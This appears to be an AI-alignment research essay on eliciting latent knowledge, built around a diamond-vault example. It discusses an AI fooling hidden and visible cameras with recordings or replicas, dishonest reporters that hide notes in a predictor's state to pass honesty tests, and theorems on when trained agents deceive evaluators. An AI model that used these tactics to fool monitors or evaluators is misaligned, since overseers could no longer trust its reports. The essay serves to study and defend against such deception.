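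In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's post, a defender of hidden sensors replies that the operators control the AI's data. If all the data predates the new camera and leaves out the owner's habits, training is unlikely to produce a policy that accounts for that particular camera. This argument is reasonable for the training period but weaker once the AI is working in the building, where its live footage may show the camera or the person who installs it.

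The same commenter also suggests a way to remove the incentive to fool the hidden camera:

1. Train a judge that locates the diamond from the AI's actions and the readings of both cameras. Choose examples in which the only way to do well is to trust the hidden camera when it disagrees with the rest.
2. When rating the AI's plans, give the judge a fixed, uneventful recording in place of the hidden camera's readings.

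A plan can't get a better rating by fooling the hidden camera, because the judge never receives that camera's real output. The commenter calls the idea half-baked. Its serious flaw is that the judge has learned to rely on the hidden camera but is now always shown a quiet vault in place of the real output. A plan that steals the diamond in full view of that camera can therefore get the same rating as one that protects it.

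Hidden sensors are still useful as alarms. An AI whose plans are rated only on the visible camera has no reason to fool a hidden one, so a disagreement between the two is strong evidence of tampering. But a replica fools both cameras even if the AI meant to fool only one. The alarm also gets weaker each time the owner acts on it, because engineers who keep changing the system until the cameras agree may select a system that fools both.

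### Imagined sensors

If a model could predict what a sensor *would* have shown, nobody would need to install the sensor. As described earlier, the Alignment Research Center objects that such a model may behave badly on questions about a sensor when it has information that the sensor isn't there, and that some tampering would defeat any sensor, installed or hypothetical.

The defender of hidden sensors thinks that training can overcome the problem of nonexistence and describes a way to do it:

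1. Put a camera in the middle of the vault and have it turn through a full circle.
2. Mount a microphone on the wall, turn it on, and have the camera make the same circle again.
3. Train the model to predict the microphone's recording from the *first* video, in which there is no microphone.

To do well on this task, a model must predict what an absent microphone would pick up if it were there, rather than silence. The commenter extends the method to tampering. A robot arm damages a microphone, a new one replaces it, and someone walks past. The engineers then join the two recordings and mark the damaged period with a warning signal, so the model learns to predict the readings of a sensor that recovers from interference.

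The commenter also proposes rewording the question "what would a camera mounted here see?", because it invites the model to consider whether there is a camera. The new question would ask what image file would result if the light passing through a pinhole at one set of coordinates fell on a plane at another, and someone then digitized the image in the usual format.

This wording does surprisingly well on the cases above, failing only on the replica, which also reflects light. Nobody enters a corridor or opens a door, and there is no camera for the AI to find. At noon the pedestal is bare, so the light from it shows a bare pedestal, whatever device is waiting in the next room. The wording works because it supposes very little. The light is already crossing the vault, and the question is about where it goes.

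In reply, the Alignment Research Center says that a model trained on constructed examples may just learn to predict the process the engineers used to construct them. It adds that training a system to report what an ideal sensor would show seems to run into the same problems as training it to report what is actually happening.

### Where the repairs lead

The repaired inspection clause is heading in the same direction. Suppose we make the inspector impossible to deceive, so that R = G_look whenever I = 1. Suppose we also freeze the vault, so that G_look = G_noon. Then

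R = G_look = G_noon.

The report now equals the true answer in every case in the table, but the inspector no longer contributes anything to it. We could remove the jeweler altogether and the right answer to "is the diamond in the vault?" would be the same. Each repair removed one way for the imagined visit to make a difference. None is left, so the counterfactual question is now equivalent to asking what is in the vault at noon.

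A defender of inspection standards could reply that the visitor still helps to settle what "in the vault" means. If the diamond has slipped into a crack in the floor, a person who finds it there can say whether that counts as what the owner meant. This is useful, but anyone who knows where the diamond is could do the same, however they found out.

The repairs also make the standard harder to apply. The original standard was attractive because a labeler could apply it by sending someone to look, but nobody can send an undeceivable inspector into a frozen vault. A real guard who opens the door sets off the device, sees the diamond arrive or finds it already there, and truthfully reports it present. That report is correct for when the guard looked but wrong for noon. Real inspections therefore can't supply correct labels for the repaired standard on the days when the repairs matter.

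The drafter can settle for less than the ideal by naming a particular jeweler, a particular set of instruments and a short list of things that stay fixed. People can then state in advance where the standard differs from the plain question about the diamond, such as when a replica is good enough to fool that jeweler. Surprise visits can approximate this standard if nothing in the building responds to the door, which the operators can partly check by searching the vault for tubes, hatches and spare diamonds.

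## Getting a trained model to answer the chosen counterfactual

Once the owner has chosen a clause, someone has to train a model to answer it. Records of past inspections are the obvious training data, but as noted earlier, they contain answers to a different question.

### Three questions about an inspection

Suppose people schedule an inspection on 9% of days and walk in unannounced on 1%, and the AI has the motive and means to steal on half of all days, all independently. In the vault model, 100,000 days then divide up like this:

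| | Days | Diamond present | Diamond missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection on the schedule | 9,000 | 9,000 | 0 |
| Unannounced inspection, nothing on the schedule | 910 | 455 | 455 |
| No inspection | 90,090 | 45,045 | 45,045 |

The chance of a diamond depends on what we ask:

- *Conditional.* Given that somebody inspected, the diamond was there on 9,455 of 9,910 days, or about 95%.
- *Interventional.* If the owner puts a person in the vault on a random day, the chance is 54,500 in 100,000, or 54.5%, because the person's arrival changes neither the schedule nor what the AI has done.
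- *Counterfactual.* In the actual case nobody scheduled a visit, nobody came, and the AI was ready to steal, so the chance that an inspector would have found the diamond is 0.

A model trained on the log to forecast inspectors' reports will learn to answer 95%. Answering 0 requires knowing that the AI had the motive and means that day. Somebody who knows only that the schedule was blank and nobody came can't do better than 50%, since the picture is the same either way. The hope is that the predictor's internal state contains the missing fact.

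*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an invented medical example in which the answers point in opposite directions. Of the patients who take a drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if officials gave it to everyone, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if they gave it to no one. The drug looks good in the records because doctors prescribe it mainly when they see a symptom that only patients with a natural resistance develop. Of the patients who died without the drug, about 2% would have survived with it.

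### What the data leave open

Suppose the log records only visits and findings. Somebody inspected and found the diamond on 9.5% of all days, and inspected without finding it on another 0.5%. Nobody looked on the remaining 90%, so an imposed inspection might have found the diamond on all of those days or on none. Given this log, the interventional answer could be anywhere from 9.5% to 99.5%, and another decade of the same records would not narrow that range.

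We can narrow the range of possible answers by assuming that the schedule is the only thing that influences both the visits and the AI's conduct. If the log also records the schedule, we can then weight the findings for each kind of day by how common those days are, which gives 0.91 × 50% + 0.09 × 100% = 54.5%. But the assumption has to come from outside the log. It fails if guards tend to look in when they hear the AI moving things about, because unannounced visits then happen disproportionately on days of theft.

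Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such gaps are normal. For any structural causal model, some other model produces the same observations but gives a different answer about some intervention. For almost any model, some other model agrees about every intervention but disagrees about a counterfactual; a model picked at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being an exception. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) explains that counterfactual facts do determine interventional ones, which in turn determine the observations, because an observation is an intervention that changes nothing.

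Experiments don't settle the counterfactual, because two vaults can give the same experimental results but different counterfactual answers. Suppose the diamond is stolen on half of the days with a blank schedule. In one vault, opening the door does nothing to the diamond. In the other, the AI has rigged the door so that opening it returns a stolen diamond but drops one that is still on the pedestal through a hatch. If the owner sends in inspectors on random blank days, they find the diamond half the time in either vault. But on a day when the pedestal was bare, an inspector would have found the diamond missing in the ordinary vault and present in the rigged one. The underlying reason, which Pearl gives in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), is that we can't take people who received a drug and run the experiment again on them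 without it. The owner likewise can't run noon again with a guard in the room.

One exception matters for training. If imposed inspections have the same result on *every* day with certain prior conditions, then an inspection would also have had that result on any such day when nobody came. In the vault model, a blank schedule and a thieving AI are conditions of this kind. The more of the day's prior conditions a model can detect, the more closely experiments can show what would have happened had a human inspected the vault that day, but logs don't record the AI's motives.

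### Do capable models learn the causal structure anyway?

We might hope that a good enough model learns the causes whatever its training data emphasize. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove something close to this in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They consider an agent that learns of some change to its environment and must choose a policy without retraining. The changes are *local interventions*, which set or transform a variable without reference to any other, and random mixtures of these. If the agent chooses optimally under all of them, then in almost all environments that meet the theorem's conditions, its policies alone let us reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that affects its payoff.

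Choices can reveal probabilities. Suppose a bystander AI, which sees neither the schedule nor the vault, bets each day on whether the diamond is there and wins 1 if it is right. The chance that the diamond is there is 54.5%, so it bets "present". We then tell it that somebody will take the diamond away with probability q. The chance of a diamond falls to (1 − q) × 54.5%, so an optimal bettor switches to "missing" when q passes about 8.3%. At the switching point the chance is 50%, so we can recover the original probability by calculating 0.5 / (1 − 0.083), which is 54.5%. In their proof, Richens and Everitt find such switching points for many mixtures of interventions and recover the whole model from them.

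The agent doesn't have to be perfect. If it falls slightly short of the best payoff, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow roughly in proportion to the shortfall, and the reconstruction may miss some weak causal links. That could matter in the vault, where a link such as "the AI hears footsteps" might make a difference on very few days.

This result makes it more plausible that a capable vault AI has the information needed for interventional questions, and that its behavior can reveal that information. It helps much less with training a reporter. The theorem assumes an agent that already adapts well, and Richens and Everitt point out that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data don't identify. Also, the reconstructed model is a causal Bayes net, which gives probabilities under every intervention but doesn't in general determine what would have happened on a particular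 day. The ordinary vault and the rigged one have the same net if we describe them only by whether somebody enters and what they find.

The theorem also assumes that the agent's decisions don't affect the environment its payoff depends on, but a vault AI does affect that environment when it moves diamonds. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change their surroundings, such as a robot in an industrial plant.

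It is harder to drop the assumption that we know what the agent is trying to achieve. Suppose the bettor gets a hidden bonus of 0.2 for answering "present". It then switches only when the chance of a diamond falls to 40%, which happens at a q of about 27%. Someone who didn't know about the bonus would infer 68% instead of 54.5%, so a model's answers can be misleading even when its picture of the vault is accurate.

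### Demski's proposal

Abram Demski, in a post called *ELK Thought Dump*, proposed using the reporter itself to create counterfactual situations inside the predictor. The idea won a prize in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 contest. It works like this:

1. Run the predictor on some footage and actions, and question the reporter about the result.
2. Choose one of the questions and a different answer to it, such as "no" to "is the diamond on the pedestal?"
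3. Find the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that makes the reporter give the new answer.
4. Recompute everything in the predictor that is downstream of the change.
5. Reset the reporter, so that it has no record of the supposition, and ask it other questions about the new state. A person judges whether the answers are plausible.

This procedure can supply labels for thefts that no labeler could detect, which ordinary training can't do. Suppose the person asks for a state in which the diamond is gone but the picture hasn't changed. A human simulator, which answers as somebody watching the screen would, says that the diamond is there. The person knows this is wrong, however intricate the theft would have to be, because they specified the theft. A direct translator reads the change from the predictor's state and answers correctly.

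The same procedure could in principle answer the inspection clause. We change the answer to "is a person at the pedestal?" from "no" to "yes" and ask what the person reports. If the predictor's state contained the variables of the vault model, the smallest suitable change would set I to 1, and recomputing would give R = 0. Setting S to 1 wouldn't work, because I keeps its old value until the recomputation and the reporter would still answer "no". If we recomputed before checking the reporter's answer, setting S to 1 would also produce a "yes" with an equally small change, and the inspector would then find the diamond.

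Demski points out that models often reason from effects back to causes, as when they revise a view of the past because of something in the present. This makes "downstream" ambiguous. If the predictor works out the schedule from who is in the vault, the schedule is downstream of the visitor in the *computation* but upstream in the world. If we then put a visitor in the predictor's state and rerun it, the predictor infers that the visit was probably scheduled and, with U_T still at 1, gives the backtracking answer again, a 91% chance of a diamond. Demski's own version avoids this by requiring the reporter to change the predictor so that it reasons as if an *intervention* had taken place, but this relies on the reporter being able to make that change.

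### Scattered facts and hidden notes

The Alignment Research Center gives two counterexamples. The first is a predictor that doesn't store each fact in a fixed place. It might keep a list of claims in an internal language, ordered by when it added them. A reporter for such a predictor can't base its answer about the diamond on a fixed set of variables, so it is unclear which part of the state to change. The center considers several ways to define an intervention in this case and doesn't think any of them works.

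The other counterexample is a reporter that leaves itself messages. It checks one part of the predictor's state. If that part looks normal, the reporter behaves as a human simulator. If somebody has altered it, the reporter decodes the alteration as something to suppose, and gives the answer a person would give after seeing the footage and being told to suppose it. Resetting the reporter doesn't help, because the message is in the predictor.

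The search for the smallest change favors this reporter. Suppose moving the diamond in the predictor's state requires changing 5,000 values, while adding a note that means "suppose the diamond is gone" requires changing 40. The search picks the note, and the answers that follow are just what a person would find plausible. With the inspection clause, the note would mean "suppose a person is at the pedestal". Someone who had watched the recording and then supposed this would expect that person to find the diamond, so the reporter answers "present" even on a day when the diamond was stolen.

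Demski had noticed the problem and suggested a possible fix. A reporter that relies on notes always reads from the same place, whatever the question, and training could penalize that. If the reporter spread its notes around instead, we could add random noise to the changed state to try to scramble them. But a reporter can protect a note by writing many copies of it, and noise might do more harm to the direct translator, whose answers are supposed to change when the state does.

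Combining noise with a penalty on large changes is better, since a note must be long to survive noise, and a long note incurs a larger penalty. The combination still fails if the predictor scatters its facts, because an honest change then requires many alterations. For example, if an honest change takes 5,000 alterations, the penalty favors a note copied 100 times at 40 alterations per copy, which takes only 4,000.

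Another repair uses two reporters trained separately, one to make the change and the other to answer questions about it. The second isn't trained to read the first one's code, but similar training may lead both to the same code, and a capable reporter may be able to break an unfamiliar one. When the pair gives a bad answer, we also don't know which reporter caused it. We could also compress the changed state before the second reporter sees it, which should discard anything that isn't needed to describe the vault. A note could survive compression if it were written as a change that affects the forecast, such as an odd shadow on the wall.

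These worst-case arguments show that a reporter *could* pass the test dishonestly, but nobody has shown that training would produce such a reporter. Each repair makes it harder to pass notes, so in practice the test might catch many human simulators. Treating a passed test as proof of honesty would still be risky.

### Honesty and the impossibility theorems

Friedl and colleagues ask what training methods of a certain kind can guarantee. They describe the training environment with a causal influence diagram, in effect a causal game with one agent, whose decision is an answer to a question about some variable. The developers choose the payoff, the training situations and the learning algorithm, but the payoff can depend only on variables they observe. A second diagram represents the agent's beliefs. It has the same variables as the true diagram, but the relationships between them may be wrong.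 An agent is *robustly capable* if it chooses an optimal policy in every situation in a given range.

An answer is *honest* if no other answer is more probable given the agent's own diagram and observations. It is *truthful* if it is correct. A referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time makes an honest but false call when they are wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for a capable enough agent whose observations determine the answer.

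Honesty in this sense requires only a best guess, so an honest answer can conceal a lot of doubt. A reporter that gives the diamond a 54.5% chance of being present is honest if it says "present". If the predictor hasn't worked out whether the AI is a thief, a blank schedule leaves the chance at exactly 50%, and both "present" and "missing" count as honest. For a vault, it would be sensible to ask for the probability as well.

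The definition is also limited to questions about the value of a variable. On a day without an inspection, the report R has no value, so the inspection clause needs a new variable, R*, the report that an imposed inspector would give. Developers can observe R* on inspected days, when it equals R, but not on other days.

Under Theorem 5.1, every robustly capable agent is dishonest if its evaluator makes *learnable* mistakes in training, meaning that the agent's best guess at the evaluator's verdict sometimes differs from its best guess at the truth. The agent gets more reward by matching the verdict. Labelers who work only from footage make learnable mistakes, since they approve every well-hidden theft. Random keying errors on 5% of days aren't learnable, because the truth is still the best guess at what the labeler will enter.

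Theorem 5.2 supposes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may still produce an agent that copies the evaluator. The proof compares two goals, giving the correct answer and giving the evaluator's answer. Both earn the same score in training and differ only where the evaluator would be wrong, as with the direct translator and the human simulator.

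### Training on inspected days

Suppose developers train a reporter only on the 9,910 inspected days, with the inspectors' reports as labels. Inspectors in the vault model never err, so the labels are perfect. Theorem 5.1 therefore doesn't apply, but the reasoning behind Theorem 5.2 does. One possible reporter outputs R*. A second outputs whatever the owner's staff would conclude, which is the inspector's finding if there is one and otherwise what the picture shows. The two agree on all 9,910 days. On the 90,090 days without an inspection, the second reporter always outputs "present" and is wrong on 45,045 of them.

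Unannounced visits are still valuable in the training data. A reporter that answers as if somebody had scheduled a visit will answer "present" every day, and the data contradict it only on the 455 days when an unannounced inspector found the pedestal empty. If the owner had used only scheduled inspections, that reporter would have a perfect score.

The owner can do better by having the reporter answer first and then drawing lots to decide whether to inspect. The reporter can't tell when it answers whether an inspection will follow, so it can't use the picture on uninspected days and something better on inspected ones. If it relies on the picture, inspectors will catch it on about half of the draws with a blank schedule. Theorem 5.2 still applies to two kinds of cases, those where inspectors themselves would be fooled, as by a good replica, and those where the reporter can tell that nobody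 will ever check, perhaps because the owner has ended the program.

### How far the theorems reach

Theorem 5.2 depends heavily on the condition that the training method is indifferent, which Friedl and colleagues define as meaning that, for all the developers know, training may produce either agent. The theorem therefore doesn't estimate how likely a dishonest reporter is. The condition fails if developers have good evidence that their algorithm tends to find direct translators, but that evidence would have to come from something other than the training score.

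The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that examine the model's internal workings, since two agents that behave identically in training may differ inside. Friedl and colleagues suggest providing feedback with interpretability methods, which are meant to reveal what a model is computing. Demski's proposal also uses the predictor's internal state, so refuting it took separate counterexamples.

Theorem 5.1 has narrower conditions because its proof relies on Richens and Everitt's result. The theorem covers only a single decision that doesn't affect the environment. A reporter's answer has no such effect if nobody acts on it, but an owner who hears "missing" will probably call the police, and then the answer does affect the environment.

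Assuming that the agent and the developers share the same variables makes the developers' task easier, so dropping the assumption doesn't avoid the impossibility. It adds another problem. If the predictor has a variable for each point in space but none for "a person at the pedestal", someone first has to specify which changes to those points would count as an inspection. Until they do, the question has no honest answer under the definition, because R* doesn't correspond to anything in the predictor's model.

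## Asking about the vault's state or history without a counterfactual

Once repaired to handle the tampering cases, the inspection clause was equivalent to asking what is in the vault at noon, which the owner could have asked from the start. In the vault model, the right answer to "is the diamond in the vault?" is the value of G. Nobody has to decide how an imagined inspector got in, what the AI noticed, or how much of its behavior stays fixed.

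### Finding the diamond in the AI's model

To answer the plain question, a reporter must be able to locate the diamond in the predictor's model of the world. Friedl and colleagues ensure this by giving the agent and its developers the same variables, but a real predictor may have no variable for the diamond. Christiano and colleagues hope the answer is still some function of the variables the predictor does have. This function would in effect translate twice, from the predictor's model to reality and from reality to the person's model. They admit they can't specify such functions precisely or explain why we should expect them to exist.

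They do give a case where the function is clear. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, and simple rules about neighboring cells determine the next step. Suppose the predictor tracks every cell, while the people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each large block. The people talk about objects such as a "D", which has size 5 and moves diagonally. A D is a particular pattern of five live cells. The predictor has no variable for a D, but the chance of a D at some place and time still has a definite value, which a reporter can find by adding up the probabilities of all the histories that have the pattern there.

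Answering a question is harder when one of its words fits reality badly. Suppose people think that miasma causes flu, while the AI's model contains viruses. If ten guests catch flu at a party, Christiano and colleagues would want the AI to say that miasma was present, since people have been using that word to track the virus. If someone poisoned the guests instead, the AI should say that there was no miasma. But they consider the concept too murky for a fair test. A diamond is much more like a D than like miasma, so the missing variable is a problem for training a reporter but gives little reason to doubt that the question has an answer.

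The plain question also works only if the predictor has worked out where the diamond is. Suppose the AI starts playing a recording at 9:00 and does nothing else, and a human thief may or may not come at 10:00. The picture will be the same either way, so if the predictor was trained only to forecast the picture, working out whether the thief came wouldn't improve its forecast. One sign that a model knows a fact, according to Christiano and colleagues, is that the fact matters to the task it was trained on. Here the forecast depends on the recording and not on the diamond's location, so the owner may get a better answer by asking where the picture comes from.

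### Asking why the camera shows a diamond

Christiano and colleagues most want narrow elicitation, their term for getting answers to unambiguous questions, to reveal the causal history behind a reassuring picture. Their example is footage of people who look safe. The ordinary explanation is that the people are safe and the cameras work. But the camera might be facing a moving picture, the people might be automata, or the data might not come from the camera at all. In each case, the footage looks normal only because someone worked to make it look that way.

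The equivalent question for the vault is "does the camera show a diamond because a diamond is there and the camera works as usual, or for some other reason?" On the actual day, the camera shows a diamond for some other reason, but the reporter doesn't have to say what that reason is. Christiano and colleagues would even accept "it just happened by chance", as long as the reporter doesn't give the ordinary explanation.

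They illustrate the idea with a hypothetical AI that describes the world as constantly changing fields, with no lasting objects. At 7:06 somebody asks it, "Is this the same chair I was sitting on a minute ago?" If nobody has touched the chair, the AI should say yes, since in the person's model the chair looks as it did at 7:05 because it is the same chair.

Suppose someone secretly replaced the chair at 7:05 with one chosen to look identical. The chair would then look the same because someone picked a good match, not because nothing had happened to it. This is true even if the swap relied on principles that no human understands.

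The history question also works for a gradual swap. If someone replaces the chair one tiny piece at a time between 7:05 and 7:06, people may disagree about whether it is still the same chair, but it is wrong to say that nothing has happened to it.

Asking about the vault's history can distinguish cases that no inspection could. The Alignment Research Center considers a robber who swaps the diamond for a replica that is perfect down to the position of each atom. No jeweler could detect the swap with any instrument, but the two histories differ. A diamond normally looks the same from one minute to the next because its atoms form a stable arrangement that small disturbances don't change. Here the robber caused a large disturbance and engineered the result to match.

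Questions about state and history can have different answers, so neither can simply replace the other:

| What happened before noon | Is the owner's diamond there? | Does the camera show a diamond because one is there and the camera works as usual? | Has the diamond stayed there all morning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | yes | yes | yes |
| The AI took the diamond and plays a recording | no | no | no |
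| The AI plays a recording but left the diamond alone | yes | no | yes |
| The AI swapped the diamond for a glass replica | no | no | no |
| The AI took the diamond at 9:00 and returned it at 11:00 | yes | yes | no |

An owner deciding whether to call the insurer needs the first question. The second is better for deciding whether to trust the screen, and for choosing between plans when the predictor hasn't tracked the diamond. The last is useful when a copy could pass every test, or when the owner wants to know about a theft that the AI has since reversed.

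### Telling the reasons apart

A reporter still has to distinguish the normal reason from the others. The Alignment Research Center plans to find an explanation, in terms of the predictor's internal computation, for why it forecasts a diamond on days without tampering. Developers would then check whether the same explanation covers a new forecast. The center says it doesn't yet have an adequate definition of "explanation".

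It does have a rule for cases where developers can't tell which explanations are innocent. Suppose a diamond appears on screen for four reasons in the training data:

| Reason | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody touched the diamond | 98.9% |
| A cleaner took it out and put it back | 0.8% |
| A clamp held it in place during an earthquake | 0.2% |
| The camera played a recording | 0.1% |

The developers are confident that tampering accounts for at most 0.5% of cases, so any set of reasons that covers at least 99.5% of cases could be the full set of innocent reasons. Every such set includes the cleaner, because leaving it out would lower the total to 99.2%. But a set can leave out the recording, so the rule raises an alarm when a new picture comes from a recording. It also raises a false alarm about the clamp, because a set can leave that out just as easily.

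A new way of stopping a robber would cause a false alarm for a similar reason, even though stopping robbers is the system's job. The center suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, and looking for the point where the causal histories of the two readings meet. On a quiet day, or when the AI has stopped a robber, they meet at the diamond being safe. If a robber has faked both readings, they meet at the robber's actions. Whether this can work depends on how an explanation is defined, and that definition is still missing.

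In some cases, there may also be no efficient way to tell the reasons apart. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses an analogy with prime numbers. Fermat's test checks whether *aⁿ* leaves the remainder *a* when divided by *n*, for a chosen number *a* smaller than *n*. Every prime passes. Most other numbers fail for some choice of *a*, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice, including 561 (3 × 11 × 17). Someone who knew only this test couldn't tell 561 from a prime, although the two pass for different reasons.

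Better tests for primes exist, and the center knows of no clear case in which two distinct mechanisms are impossible to tell apart efficiently. But it guesses there is only about a 20% chance that some precise version of "distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. If a predictor can't distinguish a real diamond from a faked picture, rewording the question won't help, even if the new wording asks about an imagined inspector. The owner would have to get the information another way, such as by sending someone to look.

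### Doubts about counterfactuals

Christiano and colleagues also express doubts about counterfactuals in an aside in their appendix about protecting people's values. They imagine a person who watches a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world. Five years later the person devotes their life to making paperclips, and nothing in between looks like manipulation. To detect the problem, the AI would compare this future with others in which the person saw different advertisements that seemed equally acceptable beforehand. In almost all of those futures, the person has no such enthusiasm for paperclips.

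The comparison requires the AI to describe how things could have gone. This is relatively easy when the alternatives are its own possible actions, because it already forecasts the results of many of them. It is much harder when the AI has to reason about other agents weighing their own options, such as an adversary or a future copy of itself. Christiano and colleagues expect this could remain an open problem even if narrow elicitation worked.

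Christiano has separately reconsidered an earlier proposal to define an AI's goals by the conclusions humans would reach if they could deliberate in ideal conditions. He would now rather define values by what people actually conclude than by what they would have said if they had stayed safe. But an AI whose goal is whatever people conclude has a reason to interfere with their thinking, so this version needs a separate check that their deliberation hasn't been corrupted.

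Both passages are about defining what an AI should value, so they don't show that "had a human inspected the vault" is meaningless or impossible to calculate. Once a standard specifies which variable to set and what stays fixed, the vault model gives a definite answer. The difficulty with other agents remains when the standard lets the AI respond to the visit, because someone then has to work out what the AI would have chosen. That difficulty mostly disappears when the AI's actions stay fixed.

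Christiano's worry about interference also applies here. If the right answer is whatever an actual inspector reports, a vault AI optimizing for a good record has an incentive to deceive the inspector. The Alignment Research Center's doubt about what a nonexistent sensor "would have shown" applies directly because it is already about facts.

It may be impossible to say what people should value without referring to conclusions they haven't reached yet. But the diamond is somewhere at noon whether or not anyone ever thinks about it, so a drafter who dislikes counterfactuals can ask directly where it is.

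### Whether "because" brings the counterfactual back

A defender of the inspection standard can reply that the history question still relies on a counterfactual implicitly. Halpern and Pearl's definition of a cause, for example, depends on what would have happened without that cause. Christiano and colleagues also use counterfactuals in their signs of knowledge. One sign compares how well the model's output does in the real world with how well it does in a world where a different answer is right.

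The vault model shows that the reply has some merit. On the actual day, we want to say that the camera shows a diamond because of what the AI did. The simplest test is whether the screen would have looked different if the AI hadn't done it. Setting A = 0 stops the recording, but it also stops the theft, so G = 1 and the camera still shows a diamond. By this test, the AI's action didn't cause the picture.

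The test works if we also hold the diamond's absence fixed. With A = 0 and G = 0, the camera shows an empty pedestal, so the AI's action counts as a cause. Splitting A into separate variables for the theft and the recording would also solve the problem, unless the AI had a backup recording ready to start when the first one stopped. We would then have to keep the backup switched off as well. So to use "because", we have to specify what to hold fixed, much as we do for the inspection clause.

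These counterfactuals are still easier to handle than a visit because they involve a recorder and a camera, not a person whose arrival the AI might anticipate. Operators can test some of them by putting a cloth over the pedestal and checking whether the cloth appears on screen, though an AI that notices it could switch to the live picture. If the Alignment Research Center finds a definition of "explanation" based on how the predictor computes its forecast, the history question may not need counterfactuals.

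### Inspection as evidence

The best defense of the inspection standard is that inspections are useful in practice. If the owner says the diamond is gone and the developer says it is there, they can inspect the vault to try to settle the disagreement, whereas the plain question gives them no procedure for doing so. They can also use inspections to check a sample of the reporter's answers. But neither use requires the right answer to depend on what an inspector reports, or would have reported.

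Suppose that, from what the owner knows, the stone on the pedestal is equally likely to be the diamond or a replica. An inspector who glances at it will report a diamond either way. If the report *defines* the right answer, the answer is "yes". If the report is only *evidence*, the chance that the diamond is there is still 50%, because the inspector would have said the same thing about a replica. Suppose instead that a jeweler reports a diamond for 99% of real ones and 5% of replicas. If the jeweler reports a diamond, the chance rises to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.05), or about 95%. The jeweler's report is stronger evidence than the inspector's, but the question is still whether the diamond is there.

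Treating inspection as evidence also lets the owner use everything the inspector notices. A guard who sees the hidden tube deliver the diamond can truthfully report that the diamond is present, but what the guard saw is also strong evidence that it was missing until the door opened.

For sample checks, the owner can use unannounced inspections on randomly chosen days, as described earlier. If the reporter is wrong on 5% of days, the chance that 59 inspections all agree with it is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. If it is wrong on 1% of days, it takes 299 inspections to bring that chance below 5%. These figures assume that each inspection would expose a wrong answer. That assumption fails if a replica fools the inspector or a device returns the diamond, and more inspections of the same kind don't help. An owner who treats the inspection reports as evidence can at least recognize this and add a different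 kind of check, such as a search for hidden tubes. If the inspection reports define the right answer, the reporter made no mistakes on those days, so there are no errors for another check to find.

Sometimes the parties need a final decision, perhaps because the developer gets a bonus for every month the diamond stays safe. They can agree in their contract that a named jeweler's report settles the payment, without agreeing that it settles where the diamond is. The developer can still train the reporter to answer whether the diamond is in the vault. If a replica turns up a year later, the bonus may stand, but everyone can agree that "present" was the wrong answer.
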